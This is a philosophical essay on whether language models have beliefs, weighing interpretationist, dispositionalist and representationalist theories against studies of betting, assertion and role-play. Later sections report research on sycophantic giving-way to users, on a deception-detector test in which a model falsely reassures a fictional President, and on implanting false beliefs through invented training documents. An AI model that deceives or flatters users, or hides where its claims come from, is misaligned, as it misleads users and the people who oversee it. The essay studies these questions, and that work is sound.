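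Researchers can test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They used 16 prompts for each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. They then tried to predict some of the answers from the others, using a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief.

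A single number could encode any set of answers if the rules for decoding it were complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder allowed only simple rules. For prompts that told the model to act if the probability was above some threshold τ, one of their rules was

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

where z is the degree of belief, and α and β are constants that they estimated from the model's answers. Suppose α is 0 and the threshold is one in three, which suits a doctor who thinks a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test. If z is 0.5, the model will order the test 67% of the time when β is 1 and 97% of the time when β is 5. If z is 0.25, the figures are 40% and 12%. So the higher β is, the more the model behaves like someone who makes an estimate and then follows the instruction.

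For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second number for each case did not improve the predictions, as we would expect if all the answers depended on a single estimate.

This is good evidence that the best models meet the interpretationist's condition on questions with two possible answers. But a hospital calculator that worked out one risk score and compared it with the threshold would pass the same test perfectly, and few people would say it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what these models do, not that interpretationism is true.

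### Dispositionalism

According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act and reason in the ways typical of that belief. Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus defended influential versions. For Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. If Bob wants to visit Burundi and believes it is south of Rwanda, he is disposed to drive south from Rwanda, which will get him there if his belief is true.

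This view is close to interpretationism, but it emphasises the believer rather than what an interpreter could make of him. It also explains why beliefs can go unnoticed. A sugar cube that never gets wet is still soluble, and Bob may believe for years that Burundi is south of Rwanda without anyone asking him. A model's observed behaviour is therefore evidence of its dispositions. On this view, if the model has the right dispositions, it has the belief, whatever its inner workings.

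Dispositionalists disagree about whether feelings matter too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish narrow dispositionalism, which covers dispositions to behave and reason, from wide dispositionalism, which adds dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends the wide version. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, and think less of the taste of a friend who does. She will also feel revolted when she sees a pair.

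On the narrow version, a language model that is disposed to output the right text and draw the right conclusions has beliefs, unless belief also requires bodily action. On Schwitzgebel's version, a model with no conscious experiences is at best a borderline believer, whatever its behaviour. Behaviour could then show that a model fully believes something only if it could also show that the model is conscious.

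Schwitzgebel includes experience in his account of belief because we ask what our friends believe partly to find out what they privately think and feel. If a woman acted in every way as if she hated dungarees but secretly felt delight whenever she saw them, we would hesitate to say that she found them hideous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that something could have beliefs without being conscious. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious.

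Both examples are persuasive, probably because they involve different kinds of belief. Finding dungarees hideous is partly a feeling, but no particular feeling goes with thinking that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The narrow version seems closer to the truth for factual beliefs, the kind people most often attribute to chatbots.

### Representationalism

According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are its best-known defenders, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept some form of it. Fodor required that these states can be true or false, have causal powers, and interact largely as common sense says beliefs and desires do. On this view, if Bob believes that Burundi is to the south, the same inner state helps produce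 his answer to Alice, his choice of road and his surprise at a faulty map.

Behaviour can be evidence of such a state but not proof, because Bob's answer, his choice of road and his surprise could in principle have separate causes. A model might answer "Burundi" because of one piece of stored information that it uses everywhere, or because of separate habits for separate wordings. If it behaves consistently across unfamiliar wordings and unusual tasks, the second explanation becomes less likely, since the model would need more and more habits, but it can't be ruled out.

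Some systems are easy to look inside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a file of sentences about what it has observed and what it wants. A program picks out the relevant sentences and gives them to GPT-3.5, which plans the character's day. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The sentences in its file have meanings, and they cause it to act in ways that make sense given those meanings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such characters have beliefs in Fodor's sense.

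This is a good argument about the characters, but we learn less from it about language models. A man who can't form new memories might run his life from a notebook, but he can use the sentences in it only because he understands them. Similarly, whether the sentences in a character's file amount to beliefs depends on what happens when GPT-3.5 processes them. An ordinary chatbot may have no such file, in which case any beliefs it had would have to be somewhere in the network.

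### Arguments that models have beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, don't rely on any of these theories. They start from what anyone can observe by using ChatGPT:

1. ChatGPT understands questions, and it reliably gives correct answers on many subjects.
2. Whatever can do this for a subject knows something about the subject.
3. Whatever knows something also believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

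They use similar steps to argue from answering to acting, and from acting to having intentions and goals, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They present this as an argument from evidence and don't claim that believing consists in giving good answers. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. In the same way, they say, the mere possibility of a mindless machine like Block's gives us no reason to doubt that ChatGPT understands us.

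The first premise is the hardest to defend. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers to sums, but we would naturally deny that it has beliefs on the grounds that it doesn't understand the questions. A sceptic will say the same about ChatGPT. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at detecting minds. They would put our reliability well above 99%, since we almost never think that a refrigerator has a mind or that a person lacks one. Many chatbot users judge that chatbots say and believe things, so on this view we have strong evidence that chatbots do, unless something outweighs it.

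But until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so our record is weak evidence of how well we would judge a machine that learned to talk from human text. Similarly, a shopkeeper who has never accepted a forged banknote may be good at spotting forgeries, or may never have been offered one. Cappelen and Dever do consider ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. A company vice-president typed to it without realising it was a program, and called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences. This suggests that people soon recognise a poor imitation, but a sceptic worries about very good ones.

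Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start from theories of belief instead. They say that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act. They argue, mostly from research on the networks' internals, that models have the representations, but they are less sure that models have the dispositions.

Many models can only produce text, which is one reason to doubt that they have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as the first player if it had already played as the second. Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into steps, write code, run tests and change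 the plan when a test fails. This behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning what the agent takes the state of the code to be.

Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user sets the agent's goal, the agent starts each session with no memory of the last, and its training may have left it with a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of aims. The first two seem minor. A secretary who books flights for her manager has beliefs about flights even though she didn't choose the destination, and a belief doesn't have to last beyond one session. The patchwork is more serious, because an interpreter can't infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour without some idea of what it wants.

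They think instability may be the most serious threat. If a small change of wording can change what a model does, the model may have no definite beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or the model might have stable beliefs but say different things to different people because it has a stable aim of pleasing the user.

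The first reply doesn't help if a model's answers change within one conversation. The second is a charitable reading, so it should predict the model's answers in advance. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves conclude that the evidence about action is not decisive.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue, more modestly, that models may have beliefs in an undemanding sense. They take people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots as some evidence of what "belief" means, and argue that models' failures or training can discredit only particular attributions. They add that some plausible accounts of belief require little of a believer. Fodor's, for example, doesn't require consciousness. A model that meets Fodor's conditions has at least an "F-belief", which they regard as a real but lean kind of mental state, so we can say that it believes things if we make clear that we mean F-belief.

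Grzankowski and colleagues argue that Fodor's conditions pick out a genuine kind of mental state, even if they leave out much of what human belief involves. This is their reply to the objection that anyone can define "belief" so that models have beliefs. The reply seems right, but it makes the argument that models have beliefs harder to complete. Even if the conditions are easy to meet, showing that a model meets them can take a lot of evidence, because an F-belief is an inner state with a particular causal role. Users' talk about a chatbot's beliefs is weak evidence that it has such a state.

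### Shanahan's case against belief

Shanahan's argument is about the bare model, meaning the network that predicts tokens, without the software around it. It has four premises:

1. All the bare model does is generate likely continuations of text.
2. Knowing which words are likely to come next is different from knowing that what they state is true.
3. Nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can tell truth from falsehood, which includes updating its beliefs in response to evidence from the world.
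4. The bare model has no access to anything outside itself against which to check its words.

Shanahan concludes that the bare model has no beliefs. To support the second premise, he points out that knowing that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't the same as knowing that something is true. The bare model continues a sentence about the first person on the Moon in the same way as one about Frodo Baggins returning to the Shire, although only the first is about the real world. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia doesn't believe what is printed in it.

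The first two premises don't prove much, because a network might predict text well by keeping track of what is true. Shanahan considers this possibility and replies that the network still has no way to check its words against the world, whatever mechanisms it has developed. So the argument depends on the last two premises.

The philosopher Grace Helton defends a requirement similar to the third. She argues that you believe something only if you ought to give it up when you get strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do this only if you can. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's later answers can reflect new evidence, even though its weights stay fixed after training, because it can learn from what appears in its prompt. This addresses Helton's requirement better than Shanahan's, because a user's message is only more text, and the bare model can't check whether it is true.

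Shanahan left open whether a larger system built around a language model could have beliefs. He thought it more reasonable to speak of belief when the system could consult outside sources, examine images or control a robot, but he judged that the systems of the time fell short. Coding agents now do much of what he asked for. Suppose an agent reports that a function works, then runs a test, sees it fail and rewrites the function. The agent has checked its claim against something outside the model and revised its code because of the result. On questions like whether a test passes or a file exists, such agents meet his last two conditions fairly well.

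Agents do less well on Burundi, since a web search gives them only more text. But most people who know where Burundi is also learned it from books and maps, so this objection can't be decisive. An agent's changes of mind may also last only until the session ends, unless it saves a note.

Shanahan has another reason for caution, which still applies when a model has tools. People learn language by living among other speakers, and they understand each other partly because they share an evolutionary history. A coding agent shares some files with its user, and a robot may share a room with its owner, but neither learned to talk by growing up among people. This makes an agent harder to interpret. But sharing this human background would be a poor requirement for belief, because it would rule out intelligent aliens whatever they said and did. If a coding agent does have beliefs, they belong to the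 whole system, so Shanahan could still be right about the bare model.

### Quasi-belief and belief*

Some philosophers have introduced new words that let us describe models without settling what it takes to have a belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers uses the word "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda if we can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. This is the interpretationist's condition for belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief" and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

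If a model keeps writing commands that work only on Linux, we can say that it quasi-believes the user has a Linux computer, and use this to predict which commands it will suggest next. Chalmers accepts that models are too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them, but he thinks they are consistent enough on many others. He attributes the quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, much like the separate agents in Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply to the problem of instability.

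Schwitzgebel's "belief*" is a similar notion, but he specifies what a language model would have to do to have one. To believe* a claim, a model should consistently state it when asked and often state it when it is relevant to another question. The model should rarely deny the claim or say that it doesn't know, and it should usually draw the obvious conclusions from the claim. This behaviour should be fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence against the claim.

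In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model said iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models of that time came close enough to believing* very well-known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but generally fell short. Newer models may well believe* more, and we can use his conditions to check this subject by subject.

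Quasi-belief or belief* is enough if we only want to predict what a system will do. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that helps nurses. While it is away, someone moves the pills, and the robot later goes to the drawer where it left them. We can explain this by saying that it believes* the pills are still there, and knowing that it was conscious would not help us predict its route. He expects people will find the asterisk too much trouble and simply say "believes".

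Talking only about quasi-beliefs leaves some moral questions unanswered. If a chatbot misleads a user, we may be able to use its quasi-beliefs to judge whether to trust it next time, but not whether it really lied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on one popular theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If we know only that a system has quasi-desires, we don't yet know whether this theory applies to it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that we must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. That is right for moral questions, but we can put off the decision for many practical ones. There is also a risk that people will say models have "only" quasi-beliefs, which implies that they lack actual beliefs, when Chalmers meant to leave that question open.

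### Is interpretationism too cheap?

Congdon also objects that even ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing to it. This kind of objection is more serious for interpretationists, who think that the right behaviour is enough for real beliefs and desires. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it to be warmer. Grzankowski and colleagues note that a loose enough version of interpretationism might also count chess computers as having beliefs.

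According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett holds that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. The thermostat fails this condition because the rule "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts everything that its supposed beliefs and desires would. ELIZA fails because a list of its keywords predicts its replies better than any desire does. The hospital calculator also fails for anyone who has the formula, since they can use it to predict the output.

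A chess computer may meet the interpretationist's test for having beliefs. Its opponents can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, though few of them could predict its moves from its code. An interpretationist can accept the odd but hardly absurd conclusion that it has a few beliefs about chess and none about anything else.

The condition that excludes the thermostat does not exclude Block's machine, because nobody could predict its replies by searching its list, whereas someone who knew the opinions of Block's Aunt Bertha could predict them quite well. An interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs for the hour its list lasts. Or she could add a condition, for example that the replies must not come from a stored list. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that the philosopher William Child calls theories with such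 additions "supplemented" interpretationism. But if she adds one, behaviour no longer settles what a system believes, which is close to what Block set out to show about intelligence.

Narrow dispositionalists who think verbal behaviour is enough for belief have the same choice. Schwitzgebel gives a stranger example, a solid balsa wood object that would always act exactly like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. On a purely behavioural theory, the wood believes they are hideous. Representationalists can say that Block's machine has no beliefs, because its replies about Burundi come from separate entries in the list and no single state produces them all.

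Anyone who is certain that Block's machine believes nothing should therefore reject the pure form of interpretationism. Rejecting it wouldn't show that chatbots lack beliefs, since they are far too small to work like the machine. It would mean that their behaviour is evidence of belief, but that having a belief takes more than behaviour.

### One agent, four verdicts

Suppose an agent plans deliveries in East Africa. It says that Burundi is south of Rwanda however the user words the question, and it sends a lorry bound for Burundi south from Kigali, the Rwandan capital. Then the user insists, without giving any evidence, that Burundi is north of Rwanda, and the agent agrees.

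An employee might do the same with an overbearing manager, and we would learn more from her next delivery than from her apology. If the agent still sends lorries south, it probably kept the belief and agreed only to please the user. If it starts sending them north, it either changed its mind for a bad reason or never had a firm belief. The table shows what each theory implies before anyone has checked.

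| Theory | Role of behaviour | Did the agent believe that Burundi is to the south? | What difference does giving in make? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | The whole pattern of behaviour settles the matter | Yes, because this explains both its answers and its route | It may have changed its mind or only wanted to please |
| Narrow dispositionalism | Evidence of the dispositions that make up the belief | Yes, or very nearly | It lacks one typical disposition, which is to stand by a belief until there is evidence against it |
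| Wide dispositionalism | Evidence of some of the dispositions, but it leaves feeling open | At best a borderline case, unless the agent is conscious | It becomes a weaker borderline case |
| Representationalism | Evidence of an inner state | Probably, but separate habits could have produced the answers and the route | The inner state may have survived the change of answer, or there may never have been a single state |

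## Saying something and believing it

The delivery agent may have agreed that Burundi is north of Rwanda without believing it. People often say things they don't believe, and they aren't always lying. A quiz contestant guesses because a blank scores nothing, an actor says what the script requires, and a guest agrees with a mistaken host to be polite. Any of them could say "Burundi is north of Rwanda", and a listener couldn't tell from the sentence alone whether the speaker believed it.

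To assert a sentence is to put it forward as true. Liars assert sentences they don't believe, so asserting a sentence doesn't prove that the speaker believes it.

Acceptance is harder to distinguish from belief, because people act on what they accept. Suppose a dispatcher thinks a bridge is probably open but plans the route as if it were closed, because a stranded lorry would delay her by a day. While planning, she accepts that the bridge is closed, but she wouldn't accept it if a friend asked her whether it was open. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that this kind of acceptance guides practical reasoning alongside belief, and that it is more than supposing or pretending. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept, and raises the same question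 about assertions in general.

People can accept something on request. But on the standard picture of belief, as *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes it, they can't choose to believe something that their evidence doesn't support, however useful the belief would be. So if an agent treats Burundi as north of Rwanda while a user designs a fictional map, and stops doing so when the map is finished, it probably only accepted the claim for that job.

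An interpreter can tell these explanations apart by changing the circumstances.

| Why the agent says "Burundi is north of Rwanda" | What to change | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| It believes it | The evidence | It says the same to every user, and stops when it sees a reliable map |
| It accepts it for a task | The task | It stops relying on the claim when the task ends |
| It is guessing | The stakes | It declines to answer when a mistake would be costly |
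| It is playing a part | The persona | It gives a different answer when the user ends the game |
| It is agreeing to please | The audience | It tells a user with the opposite opinion that Burundi is south |
| It is repeating familiar words | The wording | It contradicts itself when someone asks which country is further south |

A single test of this kind can mislead. A cautious speaker may refuse to bet on something she believes, and a prompt that assigns a persona may change what a model believes as well as how it talks.

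### What an assertion implies

In 1942 the English philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but asserting the whole sentence would be absurd. According to Moore, a speaker who asserts that it is raining implies that she believes it, and she then denies believing it. It wouldn't be absurd for her to read the sentence aloud without asserting it.

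In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, recognise that it is odd to assert something and deny believing it. They turned 200 simple claims into sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say them. Overall, the models accepted these sentences more often than flat contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, which is how people rank them. Rewording the sentences did not make any family of models accept them more often.

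The researchers then changed the scenario so that a teacher had asked Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add her own comment. With reasoning on, the models accepted the same sentence 53 percentage points more often when its first half was the worksheet line. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points, so the classroom setting had not simply made the models more lenient. This is good evidence that their judgements depend on whether the speaker is asserting something, not just on the words.

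Zheng and colleagues also asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which of those situations could have led her to utter a Moorean sentence. The two sets of answers were often inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", yet many of the same models chose this situation when asked to explain that sentence. The Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know such sentences are odd, but don't work this out from what a speaker must believe to assert something.

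That may be a little harsh, because people also stretch to explain odd remarks they would never have predicted. But the experiment was about Robin's assertions, and a model could know exactly what assertion requires of her without having any beliefs of its own for its outputs to express. A chatbot that states a fact and adds that, as an AI, it doesn't believe anything comes close to uttering Moore's sentence. Either its denial is false, or it isn't asserting the fact in the way a person would.

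### When words and bets disagree

Suppose a haulier asks a model whether a lorry will reach the depot by Friday, and the model says there is an 80% chance. The haulier then offers it a game. If it predicts that the lorry will be on time, it gains one point if it is right and loses λ points if it is wrong. If it declines to predict, it scores zero. For a model whose degree of belief is c, the expected score from predicting is

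c − (1 − c) × λ

which is at least zero when c ≥ λ / (1 + λ). Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use this rule to test real models. In the invented case, the model chooses as follows.

| Penalty λ | Belief needed to break even | Expected score if the chance is 80% | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 | Predicts |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | Predicts |
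| 9 | 90% | −1 | Predicts |
| 19 | 95% | −3 | Declines |

If the model wants points and counts each penalty at its stated size, its choices imply a degree of belief between 90% and 95%, although it said 80%. The choices put points at stake, which the statement did not, but they depend on desires as well as beliefs. A model that thinks the chance is 80% would make the same choices if it liked answering questions and treated each penalty as about a third of its stated size.

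A bet on the opposite outcome can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the haulier now offers one point if the model correctly predicts that the lorry will be late, with a penalty of 0.5 if it is wrong. Predicting "late" is worthwhile only if the chance of lateness is at least 33%, so a model that is at least 90% sure the lorry will be on time should decline. A model that gives the lorry an 80% chance of being on time but puts little weight on penalties will accept, because counting the penalty as only about 0.17 lowers the threshold to 14%. If the model accepts, the two bets can't both reflect its beliefs, since the lorry can't have a 90% chance of being on time and a 33% chance of being late. The interpreter should then put more trust in the stated 80%. If the model declines, the 90% figure becomes more credible.

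Wang and colleagues found an extreme case in which models' choices reveal almost nothing about their beliefs. They gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, difficult questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models still answered nearly every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

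Wang and colleagues then applied the break-even rule to the models' stated confidence to determine when they should answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score under high penalties from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They take such gains as a sign that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. However, a model that never answered would have scored zero, which is higher than any of the ten models scored with the rule. Much of the gain on these questions may therefore have come from answering less often.

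In another experiment, described in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various real future events were, and then had them bet at prices from the forecasting site Metaculus. No model bet in line with its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. The bets were still fairly stable, as each model mostly chose the same side when the researchers changed the instructions about how to value money.

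Some of these mismatches may be mistakes about betting. If a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market price implies 70%, the profitable bet is against the event. A model that bets on the event because it thinks the event is more likely than not counts as inconsistent, though its bet does crudely reflect its belief. Pal and colleagues first checked whether the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, and nearly all could. But neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so that check couldn't detect this mistake. The market price is also evidence that the models did not have when they stated their confidence.

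### Knowing more than one says

An interpreter can also ask whether a model's choices contain information that its statements leave out. A doctor might say that each of two patients has a 30% chance of heart disease but order a scan for only one. If she does this many times and the patients she scans turn out to have the disease more often than the others, she knows something that her estimates didn't convey.

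In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test that requires no assumption about how much the model values each outcome. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout four kinds of medical case. In one conversation the model gave a probability that the patient had the condition, and in another it diagnosed the patient or deferred. If the stated probability expresses everything the model believes about the patient, then also knowing the decision should not help anyone predict the true diagnosis better than they could from the probability alone.

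The models failed this test in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, but usually not by much. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. A second test requires that, as a model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices shift towards treating the patient as ill. Only one of the 16 combinations clearly failed it. Yamin and colleagues say that passing both tests is closer to failing to disprove that a model holds the stated belief than to proving it. A model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could pass both.

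The problem of choosing between words and bets is smaller for the newest of these models. Smolin and Wilder, who inferred a single degree of belief from many of a model's answers, found that in the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra. These questions were about patients, players and experiments. Declining to answer may be harder for models, because developers train them to be helpful, so these results don't show that newer models would do well on Wang and colleagues' test.

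When a model's statements and choices still disagree, the interpreter should go by whichever predicts its behaviour in a third kind of task. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% but bets as if it were 92%, and must also decide how many spare lorries to book. If neither figure predicts that decision, the model may not have a degree of belief as exact as either figure.

### Giving way to the user

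Pal and colleagues also studied what happens when a user objects. After a model answered a question, they told it that its answer was incorrect, whether or not it was, and gave no reasons. A model that revises its beliefs sensibly should change its answer more often when it was less confident in it. The models generally got moderately positive scores on a scale from −1 (the reverse of this pattern) to 1 (perfectly consistent with it). GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did clearly better than the others, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than much smaller models.

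A model that changes its answer when a user objects may be responding to evidence rather than flattering the user. Users who object often know something, so an objection is weak evidence, which should sway an uncertain model more than a confident one. So it matters less how often a model gives way than whether it does so more when it is uncertain. If it abandons confident answers as readily as guesses, it is probably just being agreeable, or else its measured confidence has little to do with what it believes.

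The delivery agent abandoned a claim it had stated in every wording and acted on with a real lorry. This looks more like agreeing to please than changing its mind. The interpreter could check this by having another user insist just as firmly that Burundi is south. If the agent agrees with both users, neither answer is good evidence of what it believes.

### The role-play account

According to the role-play account, all of a model's apparent beliefs belong to characters. Its training text contains the words of many people, real and invented, and to predict that text well, the model has to be able to continue what any of them says. Later training makes it usually play one character, a helpful assistant. When the assistant says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, the belief belongs to the assistant, and the model need not share it, just as an actor can play Hamlet without sharing his belief that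 Claudius murdered the king. The account explains why chatbots sound sincere, and why a new prompt can produce a new set of opinions.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* how this can affect research on lying. In one test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, and also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, which suggests that it was writing fiction. The answer would count as dishonest in this test, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. When they followed up prompts from the test with "You can stop roleplaying now", Gemini almost always dropped the persona and identified itself correctly.

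Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model from China. They then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, except with strong evidence or prompts designed to make it break its instructions. Gemini was easier to sway when it had been told "Pretend you are Qwen" or given a more far-fetched character. They think the plain statement may have changed Gemini's belief about which model it was. That is plausible, because a model can learn its own name only from its training or its prompt, so it might believe a likely name as a patient with amnesia would believe one given by a nurse.

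An actor has opinions of her own, and they come out when the play ends or the theatre catches fire. If a model is playing a part in the same sense, some change of circumstances should bring out a different view. It would therefore be evidence against the role-play account if the model kept relying on a claim after the user had ended the game, offered it a reason to be frank, and given it work in which the character doesn't matter. It would also help to compare this with what the same model does when explicitly told to pretend.

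### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came close to running this test. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, ranging from invented news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In one method, they trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents for each claim, including news articles and textbooks, all written as if the claim were true. In another, they left the model unchanged and gave it a persuasive prompt. In a third, which worked badly, they edited the weights associated with particular facts.

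One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking about cakes, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Both the retrained models and the prompted ones generally used the implanted claims in tasks like these, though less reliably when the claim was absurd.

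The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer "according to what you actually believe". They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against each claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the retrained models mostly defended it. Letting a retrained Qwen model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. In one case it noted that 350°F is commonly recommended and still chose 450°F.

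The most useful comparison is with an ordinary model that Slocum and colleagues told to pretend a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. If the retrained models had only been pretending, they should have failed in the same way.

This is strong evidence that training can produce something much more like belief than pretence, but only for some claims. The model taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, which doesn't fit well with a single firm belief. The scores exclude answers that the judge, another language model, rated ambiguous, so they may make the beliefs look more definite than they were.

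Sutradhar and Roger (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026) tried to get the same effect without retraining a model for every claim. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false claims, with each document's claim in a special tag in the prompt. They then put new claims in the tag and counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the claim and didn't mention that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers met this test, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

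The original model's behaviour resembles acceptance in Bratman's sense. When it went along with a claim, it almost always said where the claim came from. But giving a source doesn't show a lack of belief, since a passenger who says "The timetable says 9.15" usually believes that the train leaves at 9.15. The measure can miss beliefs. It can also count a claim as believed when it isn't, because a model might learn to stop naming its source without changing its attitude to the claim. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this is a problem with a further stage of training, which rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. Even after that stage, the model gave up the claims under repeated challenge more often than models retrained on a single claim did.

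A defender of the role-play account could say that retraining changed the role, so that the assistant is now a character who thinks cakes bake at 450°F. That fits all the results. But the role-play account differed from the belief account because it predicted that the model held a different view from the one it expressed in the role. If no change of persona, audience or stakes reveals such a view, the role-play account no longer predicts anything that the belief account doesn't. An interpretationist would say that the model, or at least the character, believes the claim. A representationalist could still require evidence about the inner state that produces the answers.

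### Whose belief is it?

Even if something believes that cakes bake at 450°F, the believer could be the trained model, the assistant character, or whatever takes part in one conversation. In an essay on what he calls "LLM psychology", Wilder asks how to describe a model whose personas behave in conflicting ways. The model might be a platform that simulates several agents with different beliefs. Or it might be one agent with underlying beliefs of its own, in which case the conflicts could show that those beliefs are incoherent.

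Smolin and Wilder measured part of this. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason several times about the same case, for example whether a certain player was the werewolf. They drew several separate answers from each piece of reasoning, giving 750 answers per model in each of the three subject areas. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the answer followed. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning could still help predict decisions that followed another, but usually less well than they predicted decisions that followed the same piece.

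When a question takes some working out, the trained model has a tendency, and a more definite view forms in each conversation. It seems reasonable to attribute a belief to the trained model if it appears across personas and conversations, to a character if it appears whenever the model plays that character, and to a single conversation if it depends on what happened there. By this standard, the retrained models' belief about cakes belongs to the trained model, because no prompt had to supply it. Gemini's belief that it was Qwen belongs to conversations that begin with that prompt.

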